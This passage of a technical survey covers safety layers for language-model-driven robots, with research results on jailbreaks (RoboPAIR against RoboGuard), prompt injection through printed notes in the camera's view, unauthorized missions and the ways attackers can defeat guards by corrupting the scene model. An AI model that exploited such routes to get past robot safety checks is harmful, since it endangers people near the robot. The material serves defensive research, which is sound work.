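| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
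| RoboPAIR, aimed at the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, told the guard's decisions | – | 2.5% |
| The same, plus the scene model | – | 2.9% |
| The same, plus the guard's constraints but not the scene model | – | 3.8% |
| RoboPAIR, told all of these | – | 5.2% |

The robot completed every safe task with and without the guard. Learning the guard's decisions barely changed the attacker's success rate, while full access roughly doubled it. An attacker who can read the constraints knows which hazards they leave out. Some failures involved ordinary objects with dangerous uses, such as a hammer that could be used as a weapon.

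Hiding the user's words from the guard makes such cases harder to judge. Whether fetching a hammer is dangerous depends on why someone wants it, and the guard has no information about the reason. It has to either restrict the hammer for everyone or allow it for everyone.

The 5.2% could also be higher against a determined attacker, who could easily exceed the five rounds and 15 language-model calls that each adaptive attack used. In a separate test on 70 prompts, *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* reports that RoboGuard let through four attacks prepared in advance, and seven when the attacker could read its constraints and the scene model. The paper's own system, RuleGraph, let through none of the 70 in either case, although several of its stages read the user's instruction. The paper credits the extra stages, since a later one can catch what an earlier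 one missed. Zero in 70 is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 4%.

On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard cut the RoboPAIR attack's success rate from 100% to zero over 35 harmful requests. The attacker did not adapt to the guard, and no successes in 35 trials is still compatible with a true success rate of about 8%. One request was to find a person and run into them. The scene model contained no people at first, so RoboGuard wrote no constraint and let the robot explore. After the robot detected someone, RoboGuard wrote a constraint that kept the robot away from them.

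In the simulated office building, removing the language model's step-by-step reasoning raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%. Making the model's output more random had no effect when the model reasoned, but raised the attack success rate to 25.7% when it didn't.

The planner and the guard both ran on GPT-4o, so these results help show whether a checker needs a different model. GPT-4o produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials when it read the attacker's text, but without that text it wrote constraints that stopped nearly all of those plans. Separating the inputs therefore seems to have provided much of the protection that a developer might seek from a second vendor. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because it didn't test a guard that read the user's prompt, and the logic stage also contributed to the protection. Separating the inputs also can't supply knowledge that both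 copies lack.

Ravichandran and colleagues say that RoboGuard cannot fix a badly compromised scene model, and that this weakness calls for safeguards on perception. RoboGuard is protected from an attacker only as long as nothing the attacker writes can get into the scene model.

### Writing in the camera's view

Text can enter the scene model through the camera. A robot that reads labels and signs may treat a printed note as an order, and a checker that uses the same image will read the same note.

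Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested this with photographs of a real robot's workspace. Three vision-language models had to plan how to sort fruit and vegetables into colored baskets while a misleading note lay on the table. No robot carried out the plans. The results table shows how often the plan matched what the note's writer wanted, with and without three defenses.

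| Defense | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| An instruction to ignore writing in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| A second check by the same model on the same image | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Software that blanks out all writing first | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A harmless note never changed the outcome, so the effect came from what the notes said. Giving the planner a more detailed instruction didn't protect it, and attacks on all three models succeeded most often when the operator had spelled out the sorting rule.

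The second check did surprisingly well, given that it used the same model and image as the planner. Dividing the rate with the check by the rate without it suggests a conditional miss rate of about 15% for GPT-4o and 10% for Gemini. The checker ran in a separate call and answered a narrower question, whether the plan followed the operator's command. If the blue basket is in the command and the red one is in the plan, the checker can find the mismatch with little use of the image.

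A check for physical hazards would probably do worse. Nothing in a request for warm soup contradicts a false label on the bowl, so the checker would have to judge the label itself. Samarakoon and colleagues also tested only notes that targeted the planner, not notes designed to fool both the planner and the checker. They suggest trying stronger attacks against the same defenses.

The models' explanations mentioned the note in 99.9% of the successful attacks. A checker that uses the planner's reasoning only as evidence against a plan could therefore reject any plan whose stated justification is writing in the room.

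Blanking out all writing worked perfectly here, but a household robot needs to read medicine labels and warnings. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on scenes where the writing could be a genuine warning or a manipulation. Six existing defenses made the models ignore too many genuine warnings. Their own defense separates the component that reads the scene from the one that decides what to do, and assesses how reliable the writing is. It reduced the success rate of misleading cues to about 3% and preserved more than 95% of the helpful ones.

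In the soup kitchen, such a defense would go between the VLM and the scene model. The scene model could record that the bowl has a label with certain words on it, without recording those words as a fact about the bowl. The rule layer would then have no false fact to act on.

### Safe plans that nobody authorized

An attacker can also get past every safety layer by requesting an action that breaks no safety rule. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot that should take medicine to one nurses' station but takes it to another because of a printed notice. The route is clear and the robot keeps to its speed limit, so each safety check correctly approves the plan under its own rules.

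AuthGuard-R adds a check on whether the robot has the authority to act. Before the robot sets off, the operator confirms a structured description of the mission and signs it digitally. The description names the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, the numerical limits and an expiry time. A gate with fixed rules then compares every action the planner proposes with the signed mission. It also tracks where each value came from, so text from a notice seen through the camera can inform the planner but cannot change the destination. A separate safety gate must also approve each action.

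Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote 11 unauthorized actions that broke no safety rule, and seven authorized ones. The safety gate alone accepted all 11 unauthorized actions. The two gates together rejected all 11 and accepted the seven authorized actions.

They then attacked each of two language-model planners 120 times. Half of the attacks used fixed templates, and the other half adapted to the planner's replies.

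| Planner | Attack | Planner departed from the mission | Gate rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Adaptive | 12 of 60 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adaptive | 36 of 60 | 36 |

The gate stopped all 109 unauthorized actions, but that result is less informative than it looks. The researchers counted an action as unauthorized when it changed a protected part of the mission, which is almost exactly what the gate tests for. The difference between the planners is more useful to know. The two models differed greatly in how often they proposed unauthorized actions, so a developer who relied on the planner's own judgment would have had very different protection depending on the model. The tests covered only symbolic actions, with no simulator or robot to carry them out.

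This kind of gate is likely to fail when the signed mission omits a condition, as happened in one early run. The robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but the mission didn't include that condition, so the gate accepted an unauthorized return. After the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. Signatures also don't stop a dangerous mission that the operator approved. A signed request to heat the soup would authorize heating the bowl with the spoon in it.

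If a robot used RoboGuard and AuthGuard-R together, most attacks would meet only one gate able to stop them, because RoboGuard checks for danger and AuthGuard-R checks for departures from the mission. Chepuri and Srivastava warn that AuthGuard-R may approve an action in the wrong room if the robot's location software reports the right one. RoboGuard relies on the robot's scene model in much the same way. An attacker who can falsify the robot's record of where things are could therefore defeat both gates, even though no prompt can influence the logic that enforces their rules.

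### What text can make a motion filter permit

The motion filter is the hardest layer to attack with text, because it tests motor commands, which don't contain the argument that produced them. This is true even when the robot has no written plan. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* describes earlier work in which text added to an instruction steered a VLA's motor output toward a target the attackers chose. A motion filter after that VLA would still apply its limits.

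Text can, however, obtain any movement that those limits allow. The same paper points out that such filters correct the current command and do not reconsider the plan as a whole. For an attacker who controls only the instruction or writing in the room, and a filter with fixed limits, the position is roughly this:

| What the attacker wants | Will the filter permit it? |
|---|---|
| An arm movement faster or more forceful than the limits allow | No |
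| A movement into the safety distance around a correctly located person | No |
| The same movement when the scene model omits or misplaces the person | Yes |
| Carrying a knife slowly toward a toddler and stopping at the safety distance | Yes |
| Putting the bowl and the spoon in the microwave | Yes |
| Standing still while something burns | Yes |

The answers in the first two rows can change if a language model helps set the limits. KNOWS takes its target from the VLA, and Tabbara and colleagues' filter takes its list of things to avoid from words, so an attacker's text can influence either filter as well as the robot's movement.

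A developer can keep most of the benefit by letting language tighten the limits but never loosen them. In the hot-pan example, the filter would always enforce the 0.3 meters needed to avoid a collision, and a model that recognized the heat could increase the distance to 1.0 meter. An attacker might prevent the increase by persuading that model that the soup is cold, but no wording could bring the bowl closer than 0.3 meters to a child as long as the filter has the child's position right.

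## How much independence does a second sensor add?

A motion filter's minimum distance protects a toddler only if the filter's estimate of the toddler's position is correct, and on the soup robot that estimate comes from a single camera. A developer could add a second computer, a second neural network, a second camera or a different kind of sensor, each of which covers different faults.

| Addition | Faults it can cover | Faults that remain shared |
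|---|---|---|
| A second computer running the same software | A crash, a frozen processor or a power failure on one computer | Mistakes in the software, and anything the camera does not capture |
| A second network using the same camera | Some of the first network's mistakes | Hidden objects, a dirty lens, and images that are hard for any network |
| A second camera | A broken or dirty camera, and objects hidden from one viewpoint | Darkness, steam, and objects that look like something else |
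| A sensor that works on another physical principle, such as lidar | Darkness and misjudged distances | Objects hidden from both sensors, and properties that neither measures |

(Lidar measures distances with reflected laser light.)

### Two computers, one program

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a safety system for a robot that works beside people (*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*). The system runs on two matching computer boards, each with its own memory, storage and power supply. Each board independently finds people in the camera images, calculates their distance from the robot, and slows or stops the robot if they are too close. The boards also exchange regular signals and monitor each other's voltage. A language model helped turn a machinery safety standard into the distance rule during design, but it is not used while the robot runs.

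The researchers then caused four kinds of fault on the real hardware.

| Fault | Time to detect | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Lost signal between the boards | 0.05 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Frozen AI processor | 0.002 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Drop in supply voltage | 0.04 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Sensor fault | 2 seconds | 1.2 seconds |

The second board keeps working while the first restarts, so the robot stays protected during the 40-second restart. The system waits two seconds before reporting a sensor fault so that brief glitches don't trigger an alarm.

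These tests did not cover design mistakes, which both boards would repeat. If the software fails to recognize a child crouching under a table, a second copy given the same image will fail too. The boards also share the distance rule, so if the language model and the engineers who reviewed its work assumed too low a walking speed, both boards would stop the robot too late.

Suppose the shared software misses 1% of people, and each board is not working 0.1% of the time. One board then fails to detect about 1.1% of people, and two boards fail to detect about 1.0%. The second board almost eliminates the misses caused by hardware failures, but those were only about 9% of the total.

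### Two networks, one image

In a 2021 study, Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognize handwritten letters or sort small photographs into ten categories. They varied whether the two networks shared training data, a design and a method of setting starting values. Only separate training data changed the error correlation much. The figures in the rows for images that both networks got wrong come from applying the joint miss rate formula to the published averages.

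| | Everything shared | Everything separate |
|---|---|---|
| Letters: error correlation | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Letters: each network's error rate | 8.8% | 10.4% |
| Letters: both networks wrong | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Photographs: error correlation | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Photographs: each network's error rate | 27.7% | 33.7% |
| Photographs: both networks wrong | 22% | 26% |

The separate networks' errors were less correlated, but the networks were also less accurate. As a result, the share of letters that both got wrong stayed the same, and the share of photographs that both got wrong rose.

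High confidence did not mean that the networks' errors were independent either. The separate networks' errors had a correlation of 0.99 among the eighth of the photographs on which they were most confident, compared with 0.23 among the eighth on which they were least confident. Confident errors are rare, but when one network made one, the other nearly always did too. Confident agreement between two networks should therefore give a developer little reassurance.

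Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train for independence by penalizing each network for favoring the other's wrong answers. With letters, a mild penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A very strong penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

Different views of the same object helped more. The researchers gave five networks flat images of three-dimensional digits, each from a different angle, as a rough substitute for separate sensors. The average correlation was 0.24. Each network was wrong about 25% of the time, and all five were wrong at once about 3% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the latter figure would have been about 0.1%. The researchers warn that these results do not directly apply to physically different sensors such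 as cameras and lidar.

For very good detectors, even a correlation of 0.01 between their errors is too high. Two detectors that each miss one person in 10,000 would then both miss about one in a million, a hundred times as many as if the errors were independent. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing that the correlation is low enough would take about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

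### Separate channels in cars

Combining several sensors does not necessarily create a backup. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that developers of self-driving cars traditionally merge camera, radar and lidar data into one description of the road, which gives overlapping coverage but no independence. It proposes separate channels, such as one that can drive the car with only radar and lidar if mud covers the camera.

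BMW took a similar approach in its first car that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which they can do in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometers per hour. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplified version of the design. Radar, camera and lidar each have their own object-tracking software, built on neural networks with separate training data. The car makes an emergency stop if at least two of the three channels request one, so a false alarm or a miss in a single channel can't determine whether the car stops.

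They illustrate the benefit with invented test results, in which the three sensors miss zero, one and two of 1,000 pedestrians. After allowing for the small sample, they calculate that the vote would fail about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters if the misses were independent. If a shared cause hid one pedestrian in 10,000 from two of the sensors, the vote would fail about 11 times in 100,000, and the 1,000 tests would have only a 10% chance of including even one such case.

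Werling and colleagues give a realistic example of a shared cause. Radar and lidar software can both have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from the background. If both miss it, they outvote the camera even when the camera has detected the object. Letting any one channel stop the car would solve this, but then a false alarm from any channel would also stop it. A slow household robot can tolerate more unnecessary stops than a car, although stopping is also risky when the robot is holding a hot pan.

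### A learned detector and a simple one

A safety channel can also differ from the main one in how it interprets its data. Perception Simplex, a design for self-driving cars, pairs a learned perception system with an obstacle detector simple enough to analyze mathematically. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) explain and extend this design in *Synergistic Simplex*.

1. The learned layer detects objects and lanes and proposes how to steer, accelerate and brake.
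2. The safety layer uses a fixed geometric method to group lidar readings into obstacles. It doesn't identify them.
3. Mathematical analysis shows which obstacles this method is certain to detect. The condition is height ≥ k × distance + b, where k and b depend on the lidar and the method.
4. This condition determines a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time.
5. If the learned layer has missed an obstacle that the safety layer considers dangerous, the safety layer brakes until the car stops.

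Perception Simplex often brakes unnecessarily because its safety layer has no information about lanes, so a car parked safely beside the road can trigger a full stop.

Synergistic Simplex lets the layers exchange information. Before overriding the learned layer, the safety layer sends it the limit its plan would break and lets it propose another. The safety layer checks the new plan and brakes if that plan is also unsafe. The learned layer also sends the positions of the lane boundaries, which the safety layer uses to brake for obstacles in the car's own lane, ease off the accelerator for those in the next lane, and ignore those farther away.

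Both designs guarantee that the car will not hit an obstacle if the only fault is that the learned layer fails to detect it. The guarantee assumes that the sensors work, the car stays below the maximum speed, and the obstacle is stationary or moving away. It would not cover a toddler walking toward a robot. The height condition also matters in a home, because a robot would have to be closer to a crawling baby than to a standing adult to be certain of detecting them, so it would have to move more slowly.

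Bansal and colleagues tested the designs in a driving simulator with no other traffic. They made the learned layer miss a stationary obstacle by replaying its actions from an empty road. Each result covers ten runs.

| | Collisions with an obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed with an obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned layer alone | 10 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 |
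| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 | 7 |

The learned layer in this simulator could not accept limits from the safety layer, so the researchers tested that part of the exchange in another simulator, where the car found a safe way past an obstacle in its lane in 29 of 39 runs. No test combined both parts of the exchange.

### Does cooperation cost independence?

The safety layer can send limits to the learned layer without losing independence, because it checks the new plan as strictly as the first. Using the learned layer's lane boundaries makes the safety layer less independent, because a misplaced boundary could make it ignore an obstacle directly ahead.

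Bansal and colleagues calculate this effect for cases in which the learned layer gets both the lane and the obstacle wrong. Here, f1 is the chance that the lane error alone causes a failure, f2 is the chance that the missed obstacle causes one when no safety layer intervenes, and f3 is the chance that the lane error also misleads the safety layer. The last column uses invented values of 10% for f1, 80% for f2 and 50% for f3.

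| Design | Chance of failure when both are wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | f1 | 10% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f1 + f2 × f3 − f1 × f2 × f3 | 46% |
| Learned layer alone | f1 + f2 − f1 × f2 | 82% |

Bansal and colleagues describe the extra risk as marginal, but the formula doesn't ensure that it is small. If a lane error always misled the safety layer, Synergistic Simplex would be no safer in these cases than the learned layer alone. The researchers reply that neither design's guarantee covers such cases, since a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway.

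The overall effect of lane detection and obstacle detection errors depends on how often they happen together, which the study did not measure. The study calls the two kinds of detection independent because neither uses the other's output. But both use the same sensor data, and in the simulated car both came from a single end-to-end model. Thick fog could make both fail at once. The experiments assumed that the lane boundaries were correct, so they could not reveal this problem.

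A household robot could avoid most of the downside by letting learned information tighten the safety layer's limits but never loosen them, the same rule as for language and motion filters.

### What can defeat several sensors at once

Sensors that work on different principles can still share causes of failure. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) catalogs such causes for cameras, lidar and radar. Rain, airborne dust and dirt on a sensor's cover can impair all three. So can misalignment from vibration and timestamp errors. Fog scatters the light that cameras and lidar rely on but affects radar much less.

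Their catalog is about road vehicles, but a kitchen has similar problems. In the next table, the robot has a camera and a lidar mounted together in its head.

| Cause | Effect on the camera and lidar | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A counter between the robot and the toddler | It blocks both views | A sensor elsewhere in the room |
| A clean glass door | Most light passes through, so both may miss the door | An ultrasonic sensor or a touch-sensitive bumper |
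| Steam from a pan | Water droplets scatter light, as in fog | Radar, or waiting for the steam to clear |
| Grease on a shared cover | It blurs or blocks both | Separate covers and regular checks for dirt |
| A bent head mount | Both report positions with the same error | Regular checks against a fixed marker in the room |
| A wrong clock | Both attach the wrong time to a position | Separate clocks that the robot compares |
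| A failed power supply | Both stop working | Separate supplies, and a robot that stops when readings cease |

The bent mount is especially hard to notice because the camera and lidar readings still agree. Possenti and colleagues warn that gradual misalignment in general is insidious because the system keeps running while its accuracy declines.

Researchers have released 94 software routines that add faults of graded severity to recorded sensor data. A robot developer could adapt these routines to add the same simulated steam or dirt to matching camera and lidar recordings, then count the people that both detectors miss. This would give a conditional miss rate for each cause, although simulated steam may not affect the sensors exactly as real steam does.

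### Finding the toddler but not the heat

A second sensor can back up the first only if it provides information about the same danger. *Redundant Perception and State Estimation for Reliable Autonomous Racing* (2018) describes a driverless race car that used its camera and lidar separately to estimate the position and color of track markers, so it could keep driving safely if either sensor failed.

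The soup robot has no such backup for heat. Lidar can find the toddler in a dark kitchen where the camera fails, but neither lidar nor an ordinary camera can measure the soup's temperature. A VLM may still infer that the soup is hot if steam is visible or the robot has just heated it.

Suppose a test set contains 600 collision hazards and 400 heat hazards. The camera system misses 10% of each type. The lidar system misses all the heat hazards and 10% of the collision hazards, and its collision misses are independent of the camera's.

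| | Collision hazards missed, of 600 | Heat hazards missed, of 400 | All hazards missed, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Lidar alone | 60 | 400 | 460 |
| Camera and lidar together | 6 | 40 | 46 |

The overall phi is zero because the rate at which both sensors miss a hazard, 4.6%, equals the product of their individual miss rates, 10% and 46%. A developer who measured only the overall correlation would conclude that the two sensors were independent, yet the lidar gives no protection against burns. An infrared thermometer that independently missed 10% of the heat hazards would reduce the 40 misses to four, while a second lidar would leave all 40.

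## What can rules, motion filters and certified stops catch on their own?

An infrared thermometer protects the toddler only if one of the robot's checks uses the temperature. Fixed rules, motion filters and certified stops usually have no learned component, so they don't inherit a language model's gaps in knowledge. But each tests only a few quantities and, however well it works, misses hazards that don't affect them. The evidence on these layers comes from robots, though much of it is from simulation or a handful of trials.

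### Steps that cannot work

A simple plan gate tests whether each step is possible at its point in the plan. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) builds one from about 250 lines of ordinary code. The gate tracks where the robot has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, what is open and what is switched on. Each action has preconditions. For example, the robot must have found an object and have an empty hand before it can pick the object up, and a container must be open before the robot can put something in it.

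The gate goes through the plan in order and updates its record as if each step had worked. It stops at the first step whose preconditions don't hold and reports the reason, such as an attempt to pick up a potato before opening the fridge. The language model then rewrites that part of the plan. Checking a plan takes 0.008 milliseconds on a small onboard computer.

The gate blocked 206 impossible actions across four language models and 38 simulated household tasks. The table shows how much it raised the share of steps that the simulator accepted.

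| Planner | Gain in accepted steps (percentage points) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the whole plan in one call | 10.7 | Yes |
| Reasons step by step first | 8.1 | No |
| Divides the task into sub-goals | 4.1 | No |
| SAGE, which already uses the gate while planning | 1.6 | No |

The gate helps weak planners most because they make more of the mistakes it can detect. On a separate benchmark of 305 tasks, it raised the workability of plans from two small models (3 and 7 billion parameters) by about 3.6 points, but slightly lowered it for a 14-billion-parameter model. It had no effect on whether the plans did what the user asked. A plan that heats milk when the user asked for soup can still meet every precondition.

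Bui and colleagues describe the blocked actions as unsafe, but many would have failed without causing harm. The soup plan is unsafe even though every step works. The robot opens the microwave, puts the bowl in, closes the door and switches it on. None of the five things in the record concerns metal, heat or people.

A developer can write a rule against microwaving metal by hand, but automatic methods are less likely to find it. Bui and colleagues' software recovered 14 of 16 rules from logs of which actions succeeded. However, such logs would record microwaving a spoon as a success unless the simulator treats sparks as a failure. Even a handwritten rule works only if the scene model lists the spoon. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that perception software report "unknown" when it is unsure. A rule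 can then act on that report.

### A speed limit that shrinks with distance

Many motion filters use a control barrier function, whose theory *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out. The function, h, is a number that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a gripper near a person, the simplest choice is:

h = distance to the person − minimum distance

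The filter requires that:

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. The margin h may shrink quickly when it is large, but the permitted rate of decrease approaches zero as h does. A robot that starts on the safe side and always meets the condition therefore never crosses the limit.

Many commands may satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to what the planner or VLA requested:

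minimize |u − u_requested|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α × h

where u is the velocity command. This kind of problem is quick to solve. In the filter that Park and colleagues built around a VLA, it took 11 milliseconds.

Suppose the minimum distance is 0.3 meters, α is 1 per second, and the gripper is moving at 0.6 meters per second straight toward a person who is standing still. Moving toward the person at speed v reduces h by v meters every second, so the condition becomes v ≤ h. At 1.2 meters from the person, h is 0.9 and the filter changes nothing. At 0.9 meters, h is 0.6 and the filter begins to slow the gripper. At 0.5 meters it limits the approach to 0.2 meters per second, and at 0.3 meters it allows no further approach. The filter does not change any sideways movement in the command, because that movement doesn't bring the gripper closer.

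The calculation also has to include people's motion. If a toddler half a meter away walks toward the gripper at 0.5 meters per second, the condition requires the gripper to retreat at 0.3 meters per second. A filter that treats the toddler as stationary would let the gripper keep advancing. Even a filter with the right speeds can't meet the condition if a wall behind the arm blocks its retreat.

### Soup at a safe speed

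Now the robot carries a bowl of scalding soup slowly toward the toddler, stops 0.3 meters away and holds it out. The gripper never goes too fast or too close, so h never becomes negative. The toddler grabs the bowl and is burned. Since h doesn't include temperature, no choice of α would have prevented the burn.

The motion filter cannot detect this hazard, just as the lidar cannot measure heat. It misses every such handover and so prevents none of them, even though missing them all makes its misses statistically independent of the plan checker's.

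A developer can extend the filter to any quantity that the robot can measure and predict. The tilt of a bowl is easy to put into a formula, but many hazards are not. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes tests with a real arm and a bag whose contents spill if the arm lifts it. Without a filter, the arm spilled the contents every time. Spilling is hard to express as a distance or an angle, so the filter relied on a model that predicts how the camera images will change, which brought a learned component back into the layer.

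### Limits that a language model writes

Another way to widen a motion filter's coverage is to have a language model choose its limits. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, did this on a real robot arm:

1. Software builds a 3D map of the scene from 50 to 200 images with depth readings, and labels each object.
2. GPT-4o judges one combination at a time, such as a cup of water held above a laptop. It answers several times, and the majority verdict counts. It also decides which objects call for extra caution and whether the arm may tilt what it is holding.
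3. Software turns each unsafe combination into a shape. For "above the laptop", it extends the laptop's outline upward beyond the arm's reach, and h is negative inside the result.
4. The filter adds these limits to the ordinary collision limits and makes the smallest change that satisfies them all, 45 times a second.

Where GPT-4o advises caution, the filter uses a stricter version of α. In one demonstration, this cut the permitted approach speed to a quarter. The limit on tilting is weaker because the filter discourages rotation but does not forbid it.

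People then steered the arm by remote control in eight combinations of scene and held object, five times each. In three combinations, the collision limits alone were enough. The table shows the share of time the arm broke a limit in the other five combinations.

| Objects in the scene | Held object | No filter | Collision limits only | With GPT-4o's limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
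| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Lit candle | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The zero violation counts show that the filter enforces the limits it receives, but not that those limits are complete. Brunke and colleagues counted only violations of the limits that GPT-4o had produced, so breaking a limit it had left out would not have been counted.

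In a separate test with more than 50 correct constraints, GPT-4o found 99% of them, but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were correct. When it had to list everything in one answer, it found 78%, and only 29% of its proposals were correct. The researchers adjusted the prompt until it reached the accuracy they wanted on their validation data, so GPT-4o may do worse in an unfamiliar kitchen. The extra constraints also restrict the arm needlessly, although a small user study suggests that this can have little effect on speed. People moving bottles completed 132 transfers an hour with the filter and 120 without it.

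In a real kitchen, a motion filter stopped learned controllers from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurized spray can on a stove. Such a filter can prevent a spark only if another component has identified the metal, so it would not stop a robot from microwaving a metal spoon that is missing from the scene model.

### A wrong label

In the hot-pan example from Kim and colleagues, the robot stays 1.0 meter from a child when it carries something hot, and 0.3 meters otherwise. The next table repeats the earlier calculation for both distances, keeping α at 1 per second and assuming the toddler stands still.

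| Distance to the toddler | Soup labeled hot | Soup not labeled hot |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | May approach at up to 0.5 m/s | May approach at up to 1.2 m/s |
| 1.1 m | May approach at up to 0.1 m/s | May approach at up to 0.8 m/s |
| 0.8 m | Must back away at 0.2 m/s or more | May approach at up to 0.5 m/s |
| 0.5 m | Must back away at 0.5 m/s or more | May approach at up to 0.2 m/s |

A single wrong word in a label can make a robot approach when it should retreat. If the plan checker and the motion filter both read that label, the same error leads the checker to approve the plan and the filter to shrink its safety distance.

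Suppose the label is wrong for five of every 100 bowls of hot soup. A filter with a fixed limit of 0.3 meters protects the toddler from none of the 100, while a filter that uses the label protects the toddler from 95. The second filter is a much better layer, but it is less independent, because the plan checker also has the wrong temperature in the remaining five cases.

A developer can avoid most of the damage by reversing the default, so that the filter treats every bowl, cup and pan as hot and keeps it 1.0 meter away from children until a thermometer reading shows that the contents are cool. A missing label then delays the robot instead of causing a burn.

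### A trusted backup

A motion filter edits a controller's commands, while the Simplex design, which Bansal and colleagues apply to perception in their cars, replaces the controller when it becomes dangerous. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes the design's three parts: a capable controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple controller that engineers can analyze, and a monitor that selects which one is in charge.

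The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. Nesti and colleagues first tested this on a rod that a motor must keep balanced upright. They calculated a region of positions and speeds from which the simple controller can bring the rod back, and an index that is 0 when the rod is upright and still and 1 at the edge of the region. A neural network normally balanced the rod. When a push drove the index too high, the simple controller took over and kept control until the index fell below 0.1, so that the two would not keep swapping. Strictly, the monitor should also predict the rod's state at the next moment, since one bad command could carry the rod past the point of recovery. Nesti and colleagues left this out to save computing time, and the problem never arose in their tests.

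The second test used a wheeled rover in a corridor. The monitor lowered the rover's top speed in two stages as the rover neared an obstacle, then stopped it. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor issued a stop command within a tenth of a second. A simulated attack doubled the neural network's speed commands, but the monitor limited them near the walls and the rover finished the course.

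The neural network and the monitor ran in isolated parts of one computer, so a crash or an intruder on one side could not spread to the other. But both used the same distance readings from one lidar sensor.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that motion filters can make a robot's commands jitter, while Simplex allows a robot to use its better controller only in the region where the backup is certain to keep the robot safe. Their design for mobile robots enlarges that region by switching between several backups, and it kept the robot safe when they injected faults.

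Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026) write in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* that the value of such a backup depends on what the monitor covers, how fast it switches, what the backup can do, and whether the parts can fail together. The microwave example shows why it matters what the backup can do. Even if the monitor detected the spoon after heating began, a backup that only halts the arm would leave the microwave running.

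### Robots that fall when the power goes off

The simplest backup is to cut the power, which requires no controller. When an emergency stop does this to an industrial arm, the arm comes to a standstill and stays there. Engineers can certify this kind of stop to very high standards because no software has to work for the arm to remain safe. A walking humanoid, however, falls over if it loses power.

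In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens (2026) had a Unitree G1 carry small cubes between two stations in a real work cell, within an area of 3 by 1.5 meters. A light curtain, which detects anything that breaks its beams, guarded the open side. If a person crossed it or pressed the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller sent the robot a wireless command to halt and stand still.

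They compared this with a conventional Siemens emergency stop, in which two heavy switches cut the power. That system has an estimated 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours, which puts it in the highest of the five ratings in the machinery standard ISO 13849-1. The humanoid cell has similar equipment up to the point where the stop command is sent to the robot, but nothing equivalent to the two switches.

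| Stage | Equipment in the humanoid cell | Can engineers rate it under existing standards? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a person | Light curtain and emergency stop button | Yes |
| Deciding to stop | Safety-rated controller | Yes |
| Sending the command | Wireless link with a safety protocol | Yes |
| Receiving the command | Software on the robot's ordinary computer | No, because the computer is not safety-rated |
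| Coming to a halt | The robot's own balancing software | No, because nobody has established its failure rate |

Ding and colleagues don't claim a rating for the whole cell, and even the first three stages would need a new calculation for the devices installed. They also gave the robot a lidar-based obstacle stop, but left it out of the safety case because they had not shown that it was independent.

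The last stage, in which the robot comes to a halt, also takes the most time. It accounts for up to one second of the worst-case response, which the researchers put at about 1.1 seconds. By their own figures, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds if the wireless link uses its full time limit of 192 milliseconds. The relevant standard uses a walking speed of 1.6 meters per second, so the curtain must be roughly 1.8 to 2 meters from the robot, plus an allowance for how finely it detects. The distance has to cover the worst moment in the robot's stride, because a robot with one foot in the air has to put it down before stopping, and an abrupt halt can cause a fall.

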